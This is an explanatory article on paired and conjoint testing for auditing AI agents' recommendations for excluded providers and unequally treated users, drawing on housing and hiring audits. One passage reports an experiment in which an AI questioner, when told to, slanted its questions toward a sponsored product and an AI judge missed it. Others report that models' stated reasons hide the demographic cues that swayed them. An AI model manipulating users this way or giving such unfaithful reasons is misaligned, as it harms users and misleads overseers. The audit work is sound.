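# Paired testing for exclusion and unequal treatment in AI recommendations

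## What paired testing is and the argument it rests on

Paired testing is a method for finding out whether a business, an employer or a machine treats people differently because of one attribute, such as race, sex or disability. An investigator sends two requests that are alike except for that attribute and compares the responses. Civil rights groups in the United States have used this method since the 1950s. Auditors now apply it to AI agents, systems such as ChatGPT or Gemini that search, compare and recommend or choose for a user. A person who asks an agent for a roofer, a family doctor or an apartment usually gets a short answer naming a few options. Auditors can use paired tests to check whether the agent leaves some firms out because of who owns them, or sends some users to worse options because of who they seem to be.

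### From brokers' offices to job applications

Paired testing is older than the laws it was later used to enforce. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) traces it to the Committee on Civil Rights in East Manhattan, which tested 27 rental firms in 1953 and 1954. The committee used testers, people who pose as customers to find out whether a business discriminates. A Black tester asked a broker for a certain type of apartment, and then a white tester went to the same office with identical requirements. The committee found discrimination in 22 of the 27 cases. In 1960 the New York branch of the Congress of Racial Equality began using testers to enforce a new city law. After a Black family was told that a Brooklyn apartment was no longer available, white callers were told over the next five days that it was, while callers who identified themselves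 as Black were told that it had been rented.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) made paired testing a research tool in 1977, when it ran 3,264 tests in 40 metropolitan areas (Turner and James, 2015, *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*). Three more national studies followed, the last in 2012 with 8,047 tests. All four used much the same method. Researchers draw a random sample of advertisements and give two trained testers matching incomes and household traits. The testers go separately, and each fills in a report without talking to the other. Any remaining difference in their treatment comes from discrimination or chance.

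Chance makes paired tests hard to interpret, because another customer may rent the apartment between the two visits, or the agent may be in a hurry to get home. Researchers therefore report both a gross measure, the share of tests in which the white tester did better, and a net measure, which subtracts the share in which the minority tester did better. Turner and James regard the net measure as more accurate, partly because of a small experiment in HUD's 2000 study. In two metropolitan areas, a third tester joined the pair, so two people of the same race visited the same agent. Race could not explain differences in how those two were treated, but the differences were common enough to suggest that most, if not all, of the cases favoring minority testers were random. An auditor of AI recommendations can measure random variation far more cheaply by sending the same request repeatedly, which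 is the identical-request control.

Human testers are also never identical, and they usually know what the study is for. Written applications avoid both problems. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They used birth certificates to find first names far more common in one racial group than in the other, and checked in a street survey that people associated the names with the intended group. They then assigned the names to résumés at random. The name was the cue, the part of a request or profile that signals the attribute under test.

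Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with African-American-sounding names. A white applicant needed about ten applications to get one callback, and a Black applicant about fifteen. Because names were assigned to résumés at random, the gap can be attributed to the names. The gap looks milder when the results are grouped by advertisement, as about 88% of employers treated the two groups alike, mostly by calling nobody. Some 8.4% favored the white applicants and 3.5% the Black applicants, so the overall gap comes from an imbalance within about one advertisement in eight.

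Researchers have since run paired tests on language models, and the results differ in direction as well as size. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that models rated female and minority teaching applicants moderately higher. The audit in Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024) found the worst outcomes for names associated with Black women.

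### Why a written answer is harder to audit than a ranked list

A ranked list suits this kind of comparison. If a directory ranks forty plumbers, the auditor can look up every one, change a name, and see a firm drop from sixth place to eleventh. The list also shows which firms were considered.

An agent usually returns a synthesized answer instead. It composes the text from several sources and names a few options, without showing a full ranking. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, observe that a page of search results still shows ten options, while an assistant's answer often names only three. An outsider can't distinguish a provider (a person, firm or product the agent could recommend) that narrowly missed third place from one the system never came across, because neither appears.

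The names an agent recommends also don't have to come from any pool of candidates. Ibrahim and Zaki asked a commercial model for doctors, nursing homes and other services in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas and checked the answers against official registries. They found that 11% of the recommended doctors matched a clinician in the right city when web search was off, compared with 64% when it was on. An auditor therefore has to independently establish the eligible set, which is everyone the agent could properly have named for the request.

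Written answers give reasons, which bare rankings do not, but the evidence so far suggests that these reasons don't reveal discrimination. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, had seven models choose one of five invented physicians and explain the choice, across 40,068 scored responses. Names that signaled a woman raised a physician's chance of selection by 2.5 percentage points, and names that signaled a Black, Hispanic or South Asian physician raised it by 1.3 to 2.9 points compared with white-signaling names. The models mentioned gender or ethnicity in at most 0.03% of their reasons, so reading the explanations alone would not have revealed these differences.

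AI systems also give different answers to the same prompt. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, collected 60,000 responses from AI search engines and found that two answers to the same prompt put different items first 32% of the time. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) compares the brands in answers to the same prompt on the same day, using a similarity score that divides the number of shared brands by the number of distinct brands across both lists. The average score was between 0.33 and 0.48, depending on the product category. Two lists of four brands with two in common would score 0.33. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) reports that Gemini and Google's AI Overview repeat their product picks fairly consistently, while two ChatGPT answers differ from each other about as much as ChatGPT's answers differ from AI Overview's. A difference between two single answers is therefore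 not evidence of unequal treatment. The auditor has to repeat each request many times and use the inclusion rate, which is the share of answers that name a given provider.

### Two different questions

An auditor can test whether the agent excludes providers or treats users unequally. To test for exclusion, the auditor keeps the user's request fixed and varies something about a provider, such as the owner's name. A provider is excluded if its inclusion rate is lower than that of an equally qualified comparator because of the attribute being tested. To test for unequal treatment of users, the auditor keeps the providers fixed and varies the person asking.

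Bertrand and Mullainathan varied the job applicants an employer chose among, so their study is the closer model for testing exclusion. The housing tests varied the customer, which makes them the model for testing how a system treats different users. Researchers have already applied this second approach to AI. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which GPT-4 engaged in racial steering, the practice of pointing home seekers of different races toward different areas. In that audit, GPT-4's default suggestions were closest to those it gave white home seekers.

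The same agent can pass one kind of test and fail the other. For example, it might recommend Black-owned and white-owned firms equally often overall while sending Black users to more expensive firms.

### An example, and the statistics it needs

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find someone to fix a leaking roof. The assistant reads the profiles of five equally qualified home-repair firms and names two. If it chose at random, each firm would appear in 40% of answers on average, which is the rate of chance inclusion. The auditor follows one firm, changes only the owner's name in its profile, and sends the request many times with each version. The assistant includes the firm in 40% of its answers under name A and 30% under name B.

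That is a gap of ten percentage points. Every answer has exactly two places, so the other four firms gain what this one loses, and their average inclusion rate rises from 40% to 42.5%. The test compares the two names with each other, not with the 40% chance rate. If the assistant favored firms near the top of the page, a firm might be included 60% of the time under name A and 50% under name B, and the case against the assistant would be just as strong.

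Confidence in the gap should depend on how many answers it is based on. This example uses 100 answers under each name and treats each answer as an independent draw.

The null hypothesis is that the owner's name makes no difference and any difference between the two counts is due to chance. If it were true, and the firm's real rate were 40% under both names, two batches of 100 answers would still differ by ten or more about one time in six. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis only when chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty, so they would not reject it here.

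A 95% confidence interval is a range of values for the true difference that are reasonably compatible with the data. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. Here the interval runs from about 3 points in favor of name B to 23 points against it. The same calculation on Bertrand and Mullainathan's 3.2-point gap, with 2,435 résumés in each group, gives roughly 1.7 to 4.7 points.

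Statistical power is the probability that a test with a given sample size detects a difference of a given size. With 100 answers per name, an auditor would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in three if the true rates were 40% and 30%.

Auditors use an equivalence test to check whether a difference is smaller than a margin they fixed in advance. A non-significant result cannot show this. The roofing test above, for example, found no significant difference, but its result is also compatible with a gap of twenty points. Gillani and Baig set their margin at 1.5 points, and no combination of gender and ethnicity in their data met it.

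### The argument in five premises

Even a gap that survives all this arithmetic is some way from a finding that an agent discriminates and that someone can do something about it. Getting there takes an argument with five premises:

1. The recorded outcomes capture the harm.
2. The two conditions differ only in the attribute tested.
3. The difference exceeds what repeating the same request produces, in a test large enough to tell.
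4. The system tested is the one people use now.
5. The difference breaches a rule, and someone may bring the case.

Auditors can easily neglect the first premise because they tend to record what is easy to count. In HUD's 2012 study, renters who met an agent in person almost always heard about at least one available unit, whatever their race. But HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) reports that white testers were 9 percentage points more likely than Black testers to hear about more units. A form with only the question "did the agent offer anything?" would have recorded near-equal treatment. An AI agent could likewise name the roofing firm equally often under both names but call it a safe choice under one and a cheap fallback under the other.

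The second premise can fail in two ways. A cue may signal more than the auditor intended, as when a name suggests social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this with data on mothers' education and found little relationship between social background and callbacks for particular names. A cue may also signal too little. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a system that strips names from applications will pass a test that varies only names, but in their experiments the models could still infer race and gender from the rest of the application. Passing a name test therefore shows that the agent doesn't react to names, but it doesn't show that the agent is fair.

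On the third premise, auditors of AI recommendations have an advantage over earlier auditors because they can repeat tests more cheaply than any housing study could. Ibrahim and Zaki paid about $20 for roughly 2,000 answers without web search and $163 for the same prompts with it.

The fourth premise was rarely a problem for housing testers, because they visited the same offices as everyone else. A developer, the company that makes or serves an AI system, can replace the model or turn on web search without renaming the product, and this can drastically change its recommendations. Without search, the financial advisory firms that Ibrahim and Zaki's models recommended had misconduct disclosures at up to 3.6 times the rate in the official register. With search, the rate fell below the register's. Gillani and Baig tested six small open-weight models and GPT-4o mini, so their estimates probably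 don't apply well to the agents most people consult at the end of 2026, though their method may.

The fifth premise concerns law rather than statistics. Research tests and enforcement tests have always served different purposes, and HUD's contracts keep them separate. Enforcement agencies may use the research results to decide where to test next, but not as evidence against a particular landlord. A lawsuit needs a rule that forbids the difference in treatment and a plaintiff with standing, the right to have a court hear one's claim. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court accepted that a Black tester could have standing. According to a later court brief by Fair Housing Organizations and Testers, a company's employees had told her that nothing was available but told a white tester about vacancies. An auditor who sends requests under invented names has no such obvious plaintiff.

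## What to measure in a written answer

A paired test can only find harms the auditor records. The argument's first premise, that the recorded outcomes capture the harm, therefore depends on choices the auditor makes before sending any requests. Most audits of written answers record whether the agent named a provider, which is a sensible place to start because customers rarely hire a roofer they have never heard of. But agents leave providers out for many innocent reasons, and they can name a provider in a way that puts customers off.

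### What counts as exclusion

A low inclusion rate counts as exclusion only if an equally qualified comparator has a higher rate. The best comparator is the same provider with one detail changed. Let p(A) be a roofing firm's true inclusion rate when its profile gives the owner's name as A, and p(B) its true rate when only the name is changed to B. The agent excludes the firm under name B if p(B) is lower than p(A).

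By this definition, an agent can exclude a firm even if it names the firm often. A firm that appears in 70% of answers is excluded if it would appear in 85% with a different owner. A firm's absence from answers is, on its own, weak evidence of exclusion.

One reason an answer may omit someone is that it has room for only a few names. If a town has fifty equally good accountants and an agent names three of them at random in each answer, each accountant has an inclusion rate of 6%. The chance that a single answer omits a particular accountant is 94%, and the chance that twenty independent answers all omit her is 0.94 to the power of 20, or 29%. An accountant who asked twenty times and never saw her own name would therefore have no grounds for complaint. It takes 49 answers for the chance of complete absence to fall below 5%.

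Even 49 answers are enough only if the auditor picked the accountant in advance. After twenty answers, 14 or 15 of the fifty accountants will typically still be missing by chance, so an auditor who reads the answers first and then picks someone who is missing will always find a candidate. It takes about 112 answers to bring the chance that any of the fifty is still missing below 5%.

The agent may also not know that a provider exists. When Ibrahim and Zaki tested a commercial model without web search, 53% of the financial advisory firms it recommended in the largest third of metropolitan areas matched the official register, compared with 37% in the smallest third. With search on, city size made no significant difference. An agent that has never come across a firm will name it in 0% of answers, whoever owns it. These equal rates give no evidence about how the agent would treat the firm if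 it did find it. Auditors should therefore test providers that the agent names at least some of the time, or give it the profiles directly.

Finally, demand concentrates on famous names, and so do recommendations. The restaurants that Ibrahim and Zaki's models recommended had 2.9 to 5.3 times as many Google reviews as the typical restaurant, but their ratings were only about a tenth of a star higher. For *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues put 2,070 consumer questions to versions of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek in March 2025. All three models included Tesla among their top five recommendations in roughly 90% of answers about electric cars, although the Chinese company BYD sells more electric vehicles than any other manufacturer. The researchers made several such comparisons with sales figures and rankings, and concluded that market leadership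 does not explain the models' preference for American brands. These comparisons are a useful check on fame as an explanation, but they don't show exclusion in the strict sense, because Tesla and BYD differ in far more than nationality.

A preference for well-known firms can also discriminate indirectly. If customers review women-owned firms less often, an agent that favors firms with many reviews will name fewer women-owned firms without reacting to the owner's sex, and a test that changes only the owner's name will show no gap. The firms lose the same customers as they would if the agent did react to the owner's sex, so an auditor should report this pattern, but as a difference in coverage, because the remedy and the legal position may differ.

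### The eligible set

In the accountant example, the eligible set is already known. In practice the auditor has to work out who belongs in it, and this depends on the user as well as the provider. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), an audit of AI housing recommendations, uses as its denominator only the listings that a particular user could take, rather than all listings. Similarly, an accountant who works only for large companies isn't eligible when a freelancer asks.

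An official register is the most authoritative starting point for checking that a recommended person or firm exists. Ibrahim and Zaki used Medicare's file of clinicians and the Securities and Exchange Commission's roster of 17,155 investment advisers, and counted a recommendation as real if its name and city matched exactly one entry. They dropped names that matched several entries, which excluded large firms such as Morgan Stanley.

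Names were a weak way to identify people. About 80% of the doctors recommended by the open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) had names that appeared somewhere in the national file, but so did 69% of the names the researchers made by randomly shuffling the first and last names. So they checked specialties, since they had asked only for primary care doctors, who make up 13.5% of the file. Among the open-weight model's matches in the right city, 11.4% worked in primary care, about what random names would produce. For the commercial model with search, the figure was 97.9%.

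Matching by city also misses suburban practices. Widening the area to the whole metropolitan region raised the share of the searching model's doctors that matched from 63.9% to 67.8%. A register shows that someone is allowed to practice, but not whether they have room for a new client. Many trades have no register, and most countries lack registers as detailed as these.

A directory can show which businesses AI assistants leave out. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) used Google's listings to count 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali. Four AI assistants then answered 2,208 requests for somewhere to eat, drink or work, and never recommended 85.6% of these venues. Among venues with at least fifty ratings, the share was 72.6%. Pitenin's company sells AI-visibility tools to hospitality businesses, though he published his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting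 the main data.

The denominator is only as accurate as the directory it comes from. A comparison with Foursquare, another listing service, suggested that Google's list might cover only about half of the food businesses in the area. Most of the missing ones seemed to be street stalls, hotel bars and similar places. Directories can also be out of date, and the assistants recommended permanently closed venues 93 times. An agent may also use the same directory as a source. A firm that isn't listed will then be missing from both the agent's answers and the auditor's count, so the audit won't detect the omission.

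An auditor can avoid these problems by writing the profiles, as Gillani and Baig did with their invented physicians. This ensures that every candidate is qualified, but it also puts every candidate in front of the agent, which skips the step at which most real businesses are excluded. In Pitenin's data, a venue's star rating had no detectable association with whether the assistants recommended it. Venues with more reviews, their own website and listed prices were more likely to be recommended. Among the recommended venues, assistants were more likely to name those with higher ratings first. An experiment with supplied profiles can measure only this later choice among candidates the agent already has. Gillani and Baig also found that a physician's position in the list affected the choice regardless of the profile's content, so the auditor has to shuffle the order.

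An auditor with enough money should use both a register or directory, to find out who is missing, and supplied profiles, to find out whether the attribute under test is the reason.

### Where a provider can drop out

Before answering a request, the agent may ask questions, search the web, read pages, choose which providers to name and decide how to describe them. A provider can be left out or treated less favorably at any of these steps.

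The questions an assistant asks are easy to overlook. It might ask a homeowner whether speed or tidiness matters more, but never mention price, where a rival firm does better. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with simulated shoppers. Each shopper had fixed private preferences and chose between two products that differed mainly in two features. An AI model asked the shopper one question about which features mattered more, and the shopper answered truthfully. A separate model then recommended a product. It was given the products, the question and the answer, but not told which product had a sponsor.

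Li varied only the instructions to the questioner. With neutral instructions, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. The figure was still 40% when Li told the questioner that a sale would benefit the platform but that the questioner should remain helpful. It rose to 70% when Li told the questioner to ask about the sponsored product's strongest feature and omit the rival's. Judged by the shoppers' private preferences, the slanted questions made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none.

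An AI judge reviewed 20 of the slanted conversations and correctly found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said. A separate check on whether the question had covered the important trade-off flagged all 20. The experiment is small and artificial, and the questioner slanted its questions only when explicitly told to, so it is not evidence that commercial assistants do this. It does show that an auditor who checks only whether the final answer fits the conversation can miss the manipulation. The auditor can see and record all the questions, and should give the same scripted reply in both halves of a pair.

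The next thing to measure is the model's web search. Tannenbaum, who works for a company that tracks brands in AI answers, found in *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) that ChatGPT searched the web for 18 of 23 commercial questions in a sample from real users, but for only 2 of 55 informational ones. He also studied 34,960 answers from GPT and Gemini. When neither the brand nor its website appeared anywhere in the visible search record, GPT named the brand 2.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8%. When the answer cited the brand's website but the model had not searched for the brand by name, the rates were 49.0% and 58.4%. When the answer cited the website and the model had searched for the brand by name, they were 91.4% and 100%. These are correlations. A model already inclined to recommend a brand may search for it by name, so the search may result from the preference rather than cause it.

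Brands that appear in the search results are often not recommended. In *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), who work for Unusual, a vendor in this market, sorted 533 brands by fame and classified the furthest point each one reached in about 37,000 runs. A brand could fail to appear at all, appear in the search material but not in the answer, appear in the answer without being recommended, or be recommended. In one configuration of Claude, the best-known brands turned up in the search material for 77% of relevant queries and small regional brands for 3%. Yet the models recommended the best-known brands in only 25% to 41% of the cases in which they turned up. A test that changes a name in a supplied profile covers only the late stages, where famous brands mostly drop out, so it suits them better than obscure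 brands, which mostly drop out early.

An outsider can observe some of these steps. According to OpenAI's *Web search* documentation, its programming interface returns the URLs cited in an answer, the pages the model opened and usually its search queries. Google Cloud documents a similar record of queries and supporting references. In the tests in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, ChatGPT's programming interface returned an average of 37 pages from its searches and cited about three of them, while Gemini's did not list the pages it found but did not use. An outsider cannot learn from these records why a model picked three names from the pages it had read, and there are no such records when the model answers without searching.

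A paired test can detect exclusion without any of this information because it compares only inputs and outputs. The intermediate records can help an auditor determine where the exclusion happened, and whether a developer could fix it by changing the search or would have to change the model.

### Turning answers into data

To compare hundreds of answers, the auditor needs a codebook, a set of written rules for turning each answer into the same list of facts. Adapted to a search for a roofer, and with links added, the codebook from *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* looks roughly like this:

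| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Named | The answer offers the firm as an option that fits the request. A firm the user should avoid gets a separate code. |
| Order | The firm's position when the answer first mentions it. |
| Called best | The answer calls this one firm the best, overall or in a category. "Best used for small repairs" doesn't count. |
| First-person endorsement | Phrases such as "my pick would be". |
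| Caveats | "It depends", advice to consult a professional, or a warning that the information may be out of date. |
| Price | The answer states a price for the firm. |
| Refusal | The agent names nobody, because of a safety rule, a lack of knowledge or a need for more details. |
| Link | The answer links to the firm's website, to a directory or to nothing. |

These items should stay separate in the results. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) distinguishes three things that marketers tend to call "visibility": whether a brand is mentioned at all, whether it appears in answers to requests for recommendations, and how concentrated the recommendations are on a few brands. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) notes that a list of every name that appears does not show how often each one appears.

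The way an auditor counts refusals can change the result. Suppose an agent names a firm in 40 of 100 answers to one group of users. For another group, it refuses 30 of 100 requests and names the firm in 28 of the other 70. Both groups have an inclusion rate of 40% if the auditor discards the refusals, but the second group's rate falls to 28% if the auditor keeps them. The wording of the request also strongly affects how often a model refuses. Ibrahim and Zaki's open-weight model never refused when asked to list a few well-regarded options, but it refused most of the time when asked which doctor or nursing home it would pick for a family member. Both halves of a pair must therefore use the same wording.

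The auditor must also merge variant names, since "Cole Roofing" and "Cole & Sons Roofing, Downtown" may be the same firm. Ibrahim and Zaki checked their software against 150 answers that people had labeled by hand. After they standardized the names, the share of extracted names that were correct rose from 82% to 98%, and the share of labeled names that the software found rose from 79% to 98%.

Errors in matching names to businesses can produce a false finding. In Pitenin's early analysis, the odds that an assistant would recommend a venue were 1.7 times as high if the venue was listed on Foursquare. After he repaired the software that matched names to venues, the ratio was 0.84, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The software had made more mistakes with venues that weren't on Foursquare. Paired tests are especially vulnerable to this error because the auditor often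 changes the name. If the software recognizes "Miller Roofing" more reliably than "Nguyen Roofing", the results will show a gap even if the agent recommends both equally often.

### Checking the coder

Auditors usually have an AI model apply the codebook, since reading thousands of answers by hand is slow. Rienecker and colleagues had a model extract the top five recommendations from each answer five times, took a majority vote, and had a person merge the duplicates. Jack and colleagues used two models from different companies and counted a brand only if both found it.

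Agreement between models does not replace a comparison with people. That comparison is usually measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Alpha corrects for the high chance agreement that occurs when one label is much more common than the others. If 90% of the labels are "no", two coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time, so actual agreement of 90% gives an alpha of only about 0.44.

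*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* reports alphas for agreement between an AI annotator and labels that three people had agreed on. Agreement was high on the list of recommended products (0.88), reasonable on first-person preferences (0.78) and on whether the answer called a product best (0.70), and hardly better than chance on whether the answer was an unranked list (0.08). Each figure is based on fewer than 60 answers. Before comparing two groups, an auditor should drop or rewrite any item with agreement as low as the last one.

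*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that an annotator with 95% accuracy can badly bias a result if its errors are related to the variable under study. Suppose an agent names a firm in 40 of 100 answers under owner name A and 40 of 100 under owner name B, and the annotator misses four of the mentions under name B but makes no other errors. The annotator is right about 98% of the answers, but its labels create a false gap of four percentage points between the names. Auditors can guard against this by replacing the owner's name with a neutral placeholder before the annotator reads the answer, and by checking accuracy separately for the answers under each name.

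Some disagreements between coders come from the text itself. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that agreement among human experts fell from 93% to 60% on passages where AI annotators disagreed with one another. People should read the answers on which AI annotators disagree, and if they can't agree either, the auditor should report the result with and without those answers.

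### Comparing whole lists

The inclusion rate follows one provider. To compare everything that two answers recommend, auditors use the similarity score mentioned earlier, shared names over distinct names, which is called the Jaccard overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one answer names Ace, Birch and Cole, and another names Birch, Cole and Dunn, they share two of four names, so the overlap is 0.5. If the answers use different names for Cole and the auditor doesn't notice, the lists appear to share only one of five names, and the measured overlap falls to 0.2.

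Whether a score is high or low depends on what chance would produce. Two random draws of three accountants from the fifty would overlap by about 0.04 on average. Pitenin found averages between 0.22 and 0.45 when he repeated identical requests to the same assistant, so those lists change a good deal but are far from random.

If the second answer names Ace, Birch and Cole and adds three more firms, its overlap with the first answer is also 0.5, although no firm was dropped. The score ignores order, price and tone, and it can't show which of two users received the better list. It works best as a first screen, followed by a comparison of the individual items in the codebook.

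### Two hard cases

An assistant may name a firm only to warn users against it. Suppose an assistant names a roofing firm in 40 of 100 answers whether the owner has name A or name B. Under name A it recommends the firm all 40 times, but under name B it advises against the firm in ten of the answers. A count of names would show no difference. Pitenin coded each mention as recommended, neutral or advised against. Under that scheme, the firm has 40 recommendations under name A and at most 30 under name B. A warning probably harms the firm more than leaving it out would, so an auditor should not count it as inclusion.

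Some warnings are justified, such as one about a financial adviser's disciplinary record. The paired design accounts for this because the record is the same in both versions of the profile, so it can't explain why one version gets more warnings. The auditor must choose whether to count names or recommendations before seeing the results, because with eight items in the codebook, one will often show a gap by chance.

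An AI can also treat users unequally when its recommendations are identical. Suppose two people ask for a roofer and receive the same three firms in the same order. The first person's answer reads "I'd go with Birch, they're excellent with older roofs." The second person's reads "Options include Birch, Cole and Dunn. Check their licenses before hiring." Every inclusion rate is equal and the Jaccard overlap is 1, yet the second person has received worse service. Coders can record most of this difference as a missing endorsement and an extra caveat. Checking licenses takes the user time, so an auditor can defend counting the caveat as a harm. A general impression of coldness is harder to defend, unless coders who don't know which user received which answer independently agree.

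## Pairs of providers: testing who gets left out

The argument's second premise is that the two conditions differ only in the attribute tested, so an auditor testing for exclusion needs two providers that are alike in everything except, say, the owner's ethnicity. The auditor can swap one cue in an invented profile, randomize every detail of many invented profiles at once, build a mock shop for the agent to browse, or match similar real providers. Invented profiles give the auditor the most control, while real providers come closest to what users see.

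### Swapping one cue

The roofing test described earlier is a swap. The auditor writes five profiles and gives one firm owner name A in half the requests and owner name B in the other half. The premise holds almost automatically because every other word stays the same. The auditor should put only one version of the firm in each request, because two identical profiles with different owners would give the agent a strong hint about what the test is for.

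The result applies only to the firm and competitors tested, and the same bias can change the inclusion rate a lot or very little depending on how strong the firm is. Suppose name B cuts the odds of inclusion (the chance that the agent names the firm, divided by the chance that it doesn't) by a fifth. A firm with an inclusion rate of 50% under name A falls to 44% under name B, but a firm at 95% falls only to 94%, and one at 5% falls to 4%. An auditor who happens to write a very strong or very weak profile will probably miss the bias.

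The effect of a cue also depends on how closely the competing options match. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 17 models chose between two products in a test shop, one of which had an added line of sales text, such as a claim that it was a best seller. The added line raised GPT-5's chance of choosing a product by 13 percentage points when the two products had their natural prices and ratings, by 22 points when the ratings were equal, and by 53 points when prices and ratings were both equal. A swap test with perfectly matched profiles therefore measures a cue's effect under the conditions where it is likely to be largest. Real firms are rarely so evenly matched, so the test can show that an agent reacts to a name but not how much business a firm loses because of it.

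### Randomizing everything at once

A conjoint experiment avoids relying on a single profile. Researchers write many sets of options, draw every attribute of each option independently at random, and have the agent choose from each set. On average, options with female owners then have the same ratings, prices and list positions as options with male owners. Any systematic difference in how often the agent chooses them comes from the owner's sex or from whatever else the cue for it conveys.

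The quantity researchers estimate is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). It is the average change in the probability that the agent chooses an option when one attribute moves from one level to another. The average covers all the combinations of other attributes and competitors that the experiment can produce. For a female-signaling name compared with a male-signaling one:

AMCE = P(chosen | female name) − P(chosen | male name)

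An auditor could compute this by subtracting one share from the other, but in practice researchers use a linear regression. Each option is one row of data, the outcome is 1 if the agent chose it and 0 if not, and the explanatory variables are indicators for each attribute level and list position. The coefficient on "female name" is the AMCE. Choosing one option in a set rules out the other four, so the five rows are not independent, and researchers calculate the margin of error by set instead of by row ("clustering the standard errors").

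Gillani and Baig used this design for their physician audit. Each trial showed a model five cards describing invented family doctors. All were board-certified, were accepting new patients and worked within 20 minutes of the user. The researchers randomized the patient rating, the number and recency of reviews, the fee, hospital affiliation, telehealth, years in practice, whether the practice responds to feedback, and the doctor's name. Each name signaled one of two genders and one of five ethnic groups. The requests came from three kinds of patient (new in town, chronically ill, and uninsured), each in nine wordings. With 112 sets of cards for each combination, there were 3,024 choice sets.

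All seven models saw the same sets. These runs, plus repeats under altered conditions such as reversed card layouts and profiles written like web-search snippets, produced the 40,068 responses. The researchers fixed the design before collecting the main data and the analysis plan before analyzing any of it. They also ran the analysis on a simulated chooser with planted disparities, including a bias against Black-signaling names, and it recovered those disparities.

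With five cards, a doctor has a 20% chance of selection on average. The main effects, and the fee cut that would have the same effect, were:

| Change in the card | Effect on selection (points) | Equivalent fee cut |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 | $157 |
| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 | – |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 | $42 |
| Latest review 3 days old, not 11 months | +3.8 | $19 |
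| Female instead of male name | +2.5 | $12.50 |
| South Asian instead of White name | +2.9 | $14 |
| Hispanic instead of White name | +2.8 | $14 |
| Black instead of White name | +1.3 | $7 |
| East Asian instead of White name | +0.3 (not significant) | $1 |
| First on the list, compared with the average of the other places | about +2.3 | $11 |

The name effects are small compared with the effect of a rating, but they add up. Doctors with Hispanic women's names were 5.7 points more likely to be picked than doctors with White men's names. These effects go in the opposite direction from the discrimination Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers.

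No combination of gender and ethnicity met the researchers' 1.5-point margin for equal treatment. For Black men, this result reflects uncertainty more than bias. Their estimated advantage over White men was only 0.5 points, but the confidence interval ran from 1.0 points against them to 2.1 points in their favor, which is too wide to establish a difference or to rule out one larger than the margin.

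The models' stated reasons reflected the influence of the main attributes better than that of gender and ethnicity, which they almost never mentioned. Depending on the model, 57% to 91% of the reasons mentioned the rating and 42% to 56% mentioned the price, roughly in line with their actual influence. List position came up in at most 4% of reasons, although it accounted for about 8% of the attributes' total influence.

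How far these results extend to the strongest current models is unclear. Gillani and Baig dropped DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, at the pilot stage because it used up its output allowance before answering. They also tried 50 of the choice sets on four Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. All four chose doctors with East Asian names 31% to 36% of the time and doctors with White names 12% to 19% of the time, a pattern the main study did not find. The agreement between the four is weaker evidence than it looks because they all saw the same 50 sets. If the East Asian names happened to land on cards with better ratings or lower fees, every model would favor them.

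### What else a name signals

Randomization guarantees that nothing else on the card varies with the name. But it can't separate the different things a reader may infer from the name, such as ethnicity, social class, nationality, age or religion. If an agent marks down "Nguyen Roofing" because it assumes the owner is a recent immigrant, the test will record an effect of ethnicity.

Gillani and Baig also found differences between names within the same combination of gender and ethnicity. Each combination had four first names and four surnames, which would do equally well if only the combination mattered. But the test statistic for differences between individual names was 370, where chance alone would give about 30. One or two appealing names could therefore account for much of a group's advantage. The confidence intervals describe how the models treated these particular names, and would probably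 be wider if they also allowed for the choice of names.

Auditors can respond by using dozens of names per group instead of four and asking people beforehand what class and nationality each name suggests. They can vary an explicit sign of class, such as the school the owner attended, independently of the name and see whether the name's effect shrinks. They can also signal the same attribute in another way, such as with a line saying a woman owns the firm. If the name and the line have similar effects, the shared attribute is the most likely cause.

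If all of these checks fail, the test still supports a narrower claim, that the agent mentions a firm less often because of its owner's name. That is still unfair to the owner, since nothing the agent might infer from the name concerns roofing. But it is weaker evidence of discrimination by ethnicity, which is what most rules forbid.

### Turning a bias into money

An effect of 2.5 points is hard to judge on its own. Dividing it by the effect of price gives the price change that would cancel it out:

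price equivalent = AMCE of the cue ÷ AMCE of one dollar

In the physician audit, raising the fee from $90 to $190 lowered a doctor's chance of being chosen by 20.0 points, or 0.20 points per dollar. A female name raised it by 2.5 points. A doctor with a male name would therefore have to charge about $12.50 less per visit (2.5 / 0.20) to be equally likely to be chosen.

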